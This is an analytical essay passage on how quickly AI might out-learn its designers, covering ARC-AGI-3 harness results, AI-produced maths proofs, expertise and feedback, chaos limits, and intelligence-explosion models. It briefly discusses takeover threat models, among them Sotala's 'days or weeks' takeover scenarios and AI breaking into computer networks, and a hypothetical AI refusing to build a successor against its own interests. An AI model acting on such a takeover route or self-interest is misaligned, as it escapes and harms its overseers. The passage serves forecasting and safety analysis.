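The human testers weren't trying especially hard to save moves. They received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, so they had more reason to hurry than to deliberate. An AI system that reasons at length before every move may need fewer moves partly because it deliberates more than they did. This advantage still matters in practice, because a system that thinks fast can think more before each trial, and careful thought helps most when trials are slow.

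### From under 1% to 99.9% within six months

These are some of the scores on the foundation's semi-private set of 55 games, which outsiders can't study in advance:

| 2026 | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Official | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

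A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model receives each turn. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the first models released after March, did no better than Opus 4.6, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores jumped with the Opus 5 result of 24 July, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, which is still true for brute-force methods. If earlier models also played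 about as efficiently as people once they understood a game, most of the rise in scores came from understanding more games rather than from wasting fewer actions.

At maximum reasoning, Astra needed half as many actions as people but cost roughly 25 times as much per game. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. People took a median of 8.1 minutes for a successful attempt. Action counts don't show whether a machine was faster than that, because they leave out the time spent thinking between moves.

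The count also leaves out everything a model learned before the game began. The foundation believes that developers trained models, on purpose or by accident, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 one of those tests, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the instructions never mentioned the colour code. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones to prevent this, but years of other games and puzzles may still have helped Astra.

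If its training counts as experience, Astra is probably not a more efficient learner than a person over its whole history. But that training is already over, so only the new trials add to the time it needs to learn its next skill. On that measure, Astra's result is strong evidence that a machine can need less practice than people, at least in small worlds with fixed rules, clear goals and instant feedback. The foundation says that these worlds lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real one, and doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

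### What the two harnesses let a model remember

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other on the same set of games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarizes older parts of a long session to make room, which is called compaction.

OpenAI had already criticized the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored just 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began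 to drop the oldest moves. When the researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now reports results from both harnesses. For Astra they differ most when the model does little reasoning:

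| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly helps a lot in the Standard harness, perhaps because the model has to reconstruct so much from its notes, but it makes little difference in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

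TNW's headline goes too far, though, because the adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. Sol had much the same two settings in OpenAI's own experiment and still reached only 38.3%, on public games that are easier than the private ones. Astra's 99.9% also depended on the model's ability to use the memory.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar criticism that the top score depended on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason not to compare Astra's 99.9% with another company's score in the Standard harness, but a weaker reason to reject the comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Even the lower score may be better than it looks, because the human baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester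 scored only 48% on the public games.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

Neither harness changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Everything Astra found out about a game was in the text and reasoning it could refer back to during that session. The next session starts with the same weights and none of that text. A person who plays the same game the next day still remembers the rules, but Astra would have to discover them again unless someone had saved its notes.

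A model can reuse its notes in a later session if the operators store them and show them to it. Astra wrote compact notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means the player stood at (24,20), carried nothing and faced west. In a different harness that allowed it to run code, Astra also wrote tools. In a maze game it first wrote a program to find its way, then one for fighting guards and one for predicting patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Any copy of the model can use a saved program like these as a skill straight away.

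But notes contain only what the model wrote down, and it has to find and read the right ones each time. They suit rules and procedures better than skills that are hard to put into words, such as the biologist's ability to tell a macrophage from a similar-looking dot. To teach those skills, developers can change the model's weights by training it on records of its experience. The change lasts and takes up no space in later sessions. But training requires suitable records and can damage the model's existing skills, so developers have to test the result before they release it.

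If an AI system's weights change only when its developer releases a new version, learning can be slow even when it takes few examples. With a release every three months, a lesson from the first day may not reach the weights for almost three months. Every copy then has it at once. The wait would be frustrating at a hospital with one AI doctor, but a company with a million copies might gain more from each release than its human staff learned in the same period.

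### Learning on the job

Patel used his story about the biologist to argue that AI systems are less useful than they seem because they don't pick up skills at work as people do. In the interview with Sutskever, he separated this from how much data models need, and gave mentoring as an example. A senior researcher trains a junior colleague by talking with her, showing her some code and explaining how he thinks. Models often need purpose-built exercises instead, and Sutskever had heard that all the AI companies have teams producing them.

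Forgetting can outweigh the benefit of learning quickly. Suppose a job takes an employee 100 working days to learn, and an AI system learns it ten times as fast. If the system keeps everything it learns, it is ready after 10 days. If each session lasts a day and the system keeps nothing between sessions, it relearns the same tenth of the job every day. If its notes preserve half of what it learns each day, it is ready on the nineteenth day, still far sooner than the employee.

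So lasting changes to the weights aren't always necessary. Patel's argument is strongest for jobs that depend on months of experience that nobody can easily write down, and much weaker for tasks that fit into one session. Sessions can now be longer, since compaction lets a model continue after its history has outgrown the space available. Notes can be imperfect, as the nineteen-day example shows, but they have to capture the parts of the job that come up constantly.

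Evidence on lasting learning is much weaker than the evidence on learning within a session. Some entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* try to carry lessons forward:

| Entry | What it keeps | Score on public games | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision – Continual Learning v1 (May 2026) | Changed weights, across games and levels | 63.1% | $4,788 |
| Continual Harness (June 2026) | Memory, skills and instructions that it rewrites itself | 20.5% | $774 |
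| OpenClaw (May 2026) | Memory, with tools for running code | 5.2% | $2,912 |

The entry that changes its weights did best, at a time when frontier models were still scoring under 1% on the private games. But entrants to this leaderboard report their own scores, which ARC Prize doesn't normally verify. The public games are also easier, and entrants can study them beforehand. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The entries differ in more than how they store what they learn, so we can't attribute the gap between 63.1% and 20.5% to changing the weights.

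ARC-AGI-3 is also a poor test of the benefits of lasting learning. Its designers made every game different on purpose, and treated two games as too similar if one fairly short program could solve both. What a system learns in one game should therefore help little in the next, whereas in most jobs each day's work resembles the day before. A more informative test would give the same model a month of related work twice, once with its memory wiped every evening and once keeping what it had learned, and compare how much practice it needed for the last day's tasks.

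## What can be learned from existing records and simulation

Even a system that needs very little practice has to get it somewhere. AlphaZero got all its practice by playing against itself, but a new surgeon has to practice on patients. How soon an AI could surpass its makers therefore depends partly on how much it could learn from existing records or simulations before it had to try anything in the real world.

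Kaj Sotala, then a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, considered this question in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016; revised version in *Physica Scripta*, 2017). He started with research on how people acquire expertise because no precise theory explains how an AI would.

### How people become experts

According to Sotala, expertise depends on good mental representations, the structures in a person's mind that stand for a thing or a situation. They let an expert see what matters, what should happen next and what to do about it. A novice has to reason through the options and still often chooses badly, because she doesn't know which facts are relevant.

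Sotala's revised version includes an example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than a small kitchen fire would make it, but quieter than the lieutenant would expect with that much heat. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He had noticed that it didn't behave like a typical kitchen fire, though he first credited extrasensory perception.

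People build these representations through practice, provided they get feedback. Without it, they can repeat the same mistake for years. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which researchers agreed that experts perform well or badly. These are some of them:

| Experts perform well | Experts perform badly |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Clinical psychologists |
| Chess masters | Court judges |
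| Test pilots | Parole officers |
| Accountants | Personnel selectors |
| Mathematicians | Intelligence analysts |
| Livestock judges | Stock brokers |

Weather forecasters do much the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may get a different kind of problem each time and never learn whether they solved it.

Klein trusted expert intuition more than the psychologist Daniel Kahneman did, but in 2009 they agreed on when it deserves trust. The field must have stable relationships between the signs an expert can observe and what happens next, which they called high validity. The expert must also have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. They thought medicine and firefighting have fairly high validity, while the future prices of individual stocks and long-term political events have almost none. Poker has high validity despite a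 lot of luck, because good moves reliably improve a player's chances.

A machine would need the same two conditions, regularities in the field and feedback. If feedback is missing, better records or experiments may supply it. Feedback won't help in a field without regularities, but people can be wrong about which fields have none. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and Sotala expects AI to find patterns where people see none. He mentions software that used people's Facebook likes to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

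### Learning from other people's games

Hibbard argued that a machine has to gain knowledge by interacting with the world, which takes time. Sotala replied that feedback can also come from static records. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up, and work out what they missed if they were wrong. An AI could do the same with emails, forum discussions and videos, predicting what each person will say or do next and then checking. It could study a vast number of records at once, limited only by the time needed to find, download and process them.

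Testing forecasts against existing records can greatly shorten the wait for feedback. An economist who forecasts next year's unemployment has to wait a year to check her forecast. An AI that knew nothing of events after 2015 could forecast 2016, check the answer a moment later and go on to 2017. It would quickly run out of past years to forecast, though, and the exercise would test only its memory if its training data already contained the answers.

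The success of some human forecasters suggests that a better reasoner could learn more from public information. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a certain date. The best participants, called superforecasters, mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects but did better than professional analysts with access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, so a machine that could keep track of more might do better.

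However, records don't show how an untried choice would have turned out. A chess student who looks up a grandmaster's move doesn't find out whether her own move would have worked. She can test it by playing on from there, and a computer can simulate the rest of the game exactly. Sotala acknowledges that simulating people is different. Simulated people behave as the AI already expects real people to behave, so the AI needs outside data to discover its mistakes.

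Sometimes the outside data don't exist. Suppose a parole board releases 600 of 1,000 prisoners. The records show how many of the 600 committed new crimes, but not how many of the other 400 would have. A clever reader could estimate this from similar prisoners who were released. But if the board refused everyone with a certain kind of conviction, there would be no similar released prisoners to learn from, and someone would have to release a few to find out. An AI would often have the same problem with a new plan, because the records could not show how people respond to something nobody has tried.

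### Days or weeks

Sotala concluded that the need for interaction wouldn't necessarily slow an AI's learning much. He thought an AI could master mathematics and software security largely by studying existing material. Physics would probably require new experiments, but an AI might gain enough capability from the subjects it could learn more quickly. In the 2016 version, he adds that he found no practical lower bound on how long an AI would need to become superhuman, beyond trivial physical limits. He therefore considers takeover scenarios lasting "mere days or weeks" plausible.

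Failing to find a lower bound isn't evidence that the time is short. Someone who loses a ring in a large garden can't name a minimum time for finding it, even if the search will take all summer, because the ring might be under the first leaf she lifts. Sotala didn't establish an upper bound either, so his argument is consistent with both days and decades. It gives people who plan for the worst case a reason to consider a very fast takeover, but they can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

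Some tasks have a minimum time. A drug's side effect, for example, might take six months to appear. In Sotala's argument, the AI can avoid these limits by choosing other tasks. Whether that works depends on the AI's goal. Skill in software security might get it into a computer network within hours, but wouldn't give it a tested vaccine.

The abstract and conclusion of Sotala's revised version no longer mention days or weeks. He says instead that the speed would depend on how soon better algorithms and hardware became available. It could be very high if the AI needed only larger simulations, and presumably lower if it needed new ideas. This claim is easier to defend because it specifies something that could slow the process.

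### Four sources of feedback

Sotala's examples suggest sorting fields by what tells a learner whether an attempt worked:

| Source of feedback | Examples | What it implies for a newly built superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Board games, formal proofs | It could surpass its makers without any new observations, given enough computing power |
| Fast digital tests | Software, computer security | It could improve quickly at anything a test can check |
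| Records of human behaviour | Negotiation, political forecasting | It could soon predict familiar situations well, but would have to act to learn about new ones |
| Physical experiments | Biology, materials science | It could choose better experiments from the start, but would have to wait for the results |

Many jobs belong in more than one row. A programmer can check in a second whether a payment program adds up correctly, but may need weeks to find out whether customers understand it. An AI could therefore become superhuman at one part of a job long before it could do the rest.

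Feedback also doesn't guarantee success. A thief trying a combination lock learns immediately whether he has the right number, but if the number has 30 digits he will never find it by guessing. Exact rules remove the wait for an answer, but finding something worth checking can still take a very long time.

### What happened in mathematics

The sorting implies that AI should advance unusually quickly in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without help from the outside world. People or AI systems write every step of the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies it.

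Epoch AI, a research organization, tested five AI models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, chose ones he considered difficult and important. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult a large offline collection of mathematics papers. They got credit only for a proof or disproof that passed an automatic check in Lean.

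GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in about 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved another three. These are its results on the five problems it solved at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
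| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each solution was cheap, but all the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 attempts on other problems in the set failed. Astra had exact feedback throughout and still couldn't solve most of the problems, so the difficulty was in finding a proof. Writing proofs in Lean may have made this harder. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

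All 68 problems were open in August. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, written by a model it hadn't made public. The fast view predicts this kind of rapid gain, which required no physical experiments. But OpenAI didn't follow Epoch AI's rules or budget, so the rise from 5 to 17 doesn't measure how much better the new model is than Astra.

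The whole collection is harder to judge. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the others contain errors, possibly serious ones.

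Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release and revised another 14. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on it. A system that builds on its own unchecked conclusions can spread a mistake in this way, and a faster system may build more on the mistake before anyone notices.

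A Lean check shows that a proof is logically valid, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

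In September, OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It said that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalization and verification took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team later showed that the Lean proof differs from the one in the accompanying paper. The team's leader still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. If he is right, the system could already solve it in September, although people were still struggling to follow the written proof weeks later.

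### How much was already in the literature

Some of AI's apparent discoveries in mathematics have turned out to be already published results. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

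The 2026 results go further, but they also draw heavily on the literature. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting of the ten results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

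A system that borrows from the literature deserves less credit for originality, but this hardly weakens the case that a new system could gain capability quickly, because Sotala's argument relies on this kind of borrowing. If thousands of published papers contain ideas that would solve problems in other fields, a system that has read them all can combine those ideas without waiting for anything new to happen, whereas a human specialist might never open most of the papers.

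### Biology and automated laboratories

The same distinction matters in biology, where somebody has to do the experiments. Suppose biologists study a set of enzymes for four years, then share their findings with an AI, which discovers how the enzymes work together.

The AI would have noticed something the researchers had missed, which would support Sotala's view that existing data can contain more than people have learned from them. But the case wouldn't show that an AI could have made the discovery without those data, or that it could have collected them in less than four years.

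An automated laboratory, in which robots prepare samples and take measurements, could speed up that part of the work. Suppose a human team starts one batch of ten experiments a week, and the reaction itself takes two days. A robotic laboratory could start a new batch every two days and might run 1,000 experiments in each, which would be 350 times as many experiments a week. But if each batch depended on the results of the last, the laboratory would complete the sequence only 3.5 times as fast, because the reaction would still take two days.

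An automated laboratory would also record failed experiments, which scientists often leave out of their papers, giving an AI better records to learn from. But someone has to build the laboratory first, and robots designed to mix liquids can't test a new alloy. A superintelligence that started with access to many such laboratories could learn biology much faster than an equally capable one that had to ask people to run each experiment.

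### Why more thought can't predict next month's weather

So far, a system could get the missing information by waiting or experimenting. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) discuss information that even a superintelligence couldn't get. They ask what an AI with unlimited thinking power, but still bound by the laws of physics, could predict about chaotic systems.

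In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. No instrument is perfectly precise, so every forecast starts with a small error that eventually makes it useless. Heninger and Johnson report that detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Beyond that, a forecaster does better by looking up the usual weather for that time of year.

If the error doubles at a steady rate, then

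forecast range = doubling time × log₂ (largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose errors in some system double every day, and a forecast remains useful until the error is 1,024 times its starting size. The forecast then lasts ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Now suppose engineers improve the measurements:

| Precision of the measurements | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 days |
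| About 1,000 times better | 20 days |
| About 1 million times better | 30 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only ten days to the forecast. Better reasoning could remove mistakes in the forecaster's theory or calculations, but it couldn't recover details that nobody measured. Engineers also couldn't keep improving the instruments forever, because quantum physics limits what anyone can measure.

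Some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. Next July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, but nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon that month. A superintelligence might find many more patterns of this kind. In some systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but researchers don't know how much this affects the whole brain. If the effect is strong, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a particular person over a long period. But it wouldn't need such precise control to influence many people. An advertiser, for example, can learn which advertisement sells more without being able to predict what each customer will do.

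These limits don't stop the system from overtaking its makers, because they apply to its makers too, but they do reduce how far ahead it can get at certain tasks. A superintelligent weather forecaster might be better than any human at predicting the next ten days but no better at predicting a particular afternoon next year.

### Reacting without predicting far ahead

Sotala accepts that no AI could plan for every possibility, but argues that it could still outdo people by adjusting its plans better and faster. Chess masters can't work out a winning strategy before the first move either, yet they beat novices by responding well to each new position.

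The same approach works in a chaotic system. If errors double every day, a forecaster who takes new measurements each morning never faces more than twice the original error. A rival who measures once a week faces 128 times the original error by the end of the week. The first forecaster has a large advantage, even though neither can predict the system a month ahead.

Events that nobody foresees can also have foreseeable consequences. Sotala notes that superforecasters have shown no ability to predict attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but they could predict things such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden afterwards. A system that understood people well could therefore fail to predict an event and still be the first to respond sensibly to it.

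To react, a system needs fresh information and some way to act on it. An AI that has only a library can't notice that its plan is failing. An AI that trades shares can change course in a fraction of a second, while one that manages a building project may not find out that the ground is too soft until months later, after the builders have poured the concrete.

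## How quickly AI could outpace its designers at AI research

If an AI system discovers a better way to train AI, its successor can start from that discovery and may find the next one sooner. A modest lead over human researchers could then grow into a very large one, which is why AI research matters more to the question of speed than medicine or law does. The earlier example of overtaking did not include this effect, because nothing the newcomer learned made it a better learner.

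I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

### From one generation to the next

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with three premises:

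1. There will be AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable too.

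The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th successor will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first system. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%.

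Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in their ability to design things was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right. For the argument to work, better designers would have to make an enormous difference dozens of times in a row, and the comparison shows only that this can happen once.

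The argument also works only if the generations follow one another quickly. Chalmers expects them to, because the AI designers would run on much faster hardware than a brain. He describes an extreme version, due to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers double in speed after every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

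### Having an ability and using it

All three of Chalmers's premises include the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using (he says "manifesting") its capacity to create intelligent systems. By "capacity" he means something close to capability. A qualified surgeon has the capacity to operate even when a strike or the lack of a free operating theatre prevents her from doing so. The gifted medical student from earlier doesn't have it yet, because she hasn't learned how to operate.

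The strike is like what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, and the missing theatre is like a situational one. Possible motivational defeaters include people deciding not to build a more intelligent system, governments forbidding it, or a system refusing to build a successor because it sees that the successor would not serve its interests. A war that destroyed chip factories would be a situational defeater. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen.

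Chalmers admits that some cases are hard to classify, such as a shortage of resources. If an AI has an excellent plan for its successor but not enough computers to build it, we could say either that it lacks the ability or that it has the ability but can't use it. On the second description, the shortage is a defeater and Chalmers's conclusion is still true, since it only says what will happen absent defeaters. But how soon AI will outpace its designers still depends on how many computers are available.

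### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom's 2014 book puts the issue in a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, that people and machines put into improving AI. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. With invented numbers, it works like this:

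| Situation | Effort per year | Effort needed per point | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| AI triples the effort | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| The problems also become 3 times as hard | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| They become 6 times as hard instead | 300 | 60 | 5 |

In each of the last three rows, AI does twice as much of the research as people do, but progress may be three times as fast as before or half as fast. Yudkowsky asks the same question in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

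If the returns are high enough, growth in this kind of model becomes very fast. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely intelligent, so such a model can only describe the process until some factor it leaves out limits growth.

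In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) thinks that many of these models leave out an important factor, the time it takes to design a new system, train it and put it to work. He calls this the generation time. A new system can't contribute anything until these steps are done, but the models treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in ability immediately helped to produce the next.

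Suppose a system starts at level 2, and each generation adds the square of the current level. If one generation takes six months, the levels are as follows:

| Time | Level |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 |
| 6 months | 6 |
| 12 months | 42 |
| 18 months | 1,806 |
| 24 months | 3,263,442 |

A continuous model with the same rule reaches infinity after three months, when the real system would still be at level 2, with no successor yet. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and he thinks it very unlikely that developers could make it arbitrarily short.

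His argument rules out an infinitely fast explosion, but the table shows that a very fast one is still possible even with a fixed wait of six months. The length of the wait depends on what the AI improves. It could change its own harness (the software around the model) fairly quickly. Training a new model takes longer, and a new process for manufacturing chips may take years.

### Why the gains might run out

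Thorstad thinks the whole idea of an intelligence explosion rests on weak assumptions about growth, and he gives five reasons to doubt it.

- A claim that intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.
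- One bottleneck is enough to slow everything down, as Amdahl's law implies.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.
- Better hardware hasn't brought proportionate gains in performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement.

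He also points out that fast growth often slows down. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026.

Some of these reasons are less damaging than they look. Chess and Go ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Under the usual formula, a player who gains 400 points multiplies her odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that an argument about growth in intelligence can succeed on one scale and fail on another. Thorstad has a possible reply, since he asks his opponents to say which scale they mean and why it matters.

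The history of computer chips also supports both sides. Thorstad cites a finding that research on chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. But chips kept improving at about the same rate because companies put far more labour and money into the research. If AI can do research, developers can increase the labour by running more copies of it. They can't copy factories and power stations in the same way, so the AI copies might soon have too little equipment to work with.

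A more basic reply is that AI might outpace its designers without becoming hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, which is the claim Thorstad wants to refute. He allows that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and outpacing a few thousand AI researchers may require no more than that. Ord makes the related point that models of explosive growth can be accurate for a while even if growth later levels off. If growth stopped at 50 times the human level, Thorstad would be right that AI does not become hundreds of times as intelligent as people, but it would still be far ahead of its designers.

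### Why AI research needs computers

AI researchers usually have to train a model with a new method and test it to find out whether the method works, because they can't tell just by thinking about it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

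A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers might not have enough computing power to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace extra computing. Careful researchers can choose better experiments, or test an idea on a small model before they try it on a large one. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, in which case they eventually have to run the large experiment.

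Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the same quantity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for programmers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the behaviour of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, that suggests computing and researchers can substitute for each other. If they kept the two in a fixed proportion, they probably needed both.

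The answer depended entirely on how Whitfill and Wu counted computing:

| What they counted | Estimated elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| All research computing | 2.58 | Labour can largely replace computing |
| Experiments close to the size of the best models | −0.10, or effectively zero | More labour is useless without more experiments |

The estimates differ because the best models kept growing, so an experiment at the scale of the latest model became more expensive even as computing became cheaper.

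Suppose AI gives a company 100 times as much research labour but no more computing, and that labour and computing have equal weight. Total research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero. Whitfill and Wu conclude that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion at the higher elasticity, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. They find this implausible at zero, since ideas would have to become so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion.

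Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They couldn't separate researchers from other staff, and they had to guess some of the wages. They also assumed the ratio of research computing to training computing was the same at every company in every year. They admit this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious problem because they were trying to estimate how companies adjust that number.

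A better researcher might also change the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu consider a researcher who can predict how a method will work at full size from an experiment a thousand times smaller, and can therefore run a thousand times as many experiments. Their model holds this skill fixed. If AI systems became steadily better at it, the same computers would support more and more research.

Some improvements may be worth little until there are more computers. In the extreme case, an AI could discover a much better method overnight and then have to wait for a data centre big enough to use it. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that much past progress in training methods helped large models more than small ones. They note that companies' own choices may partly explain this pattern, because companies that expected ever larger computers had little reason to look for methods suited to small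 ones.

### When people still have to do part of the work

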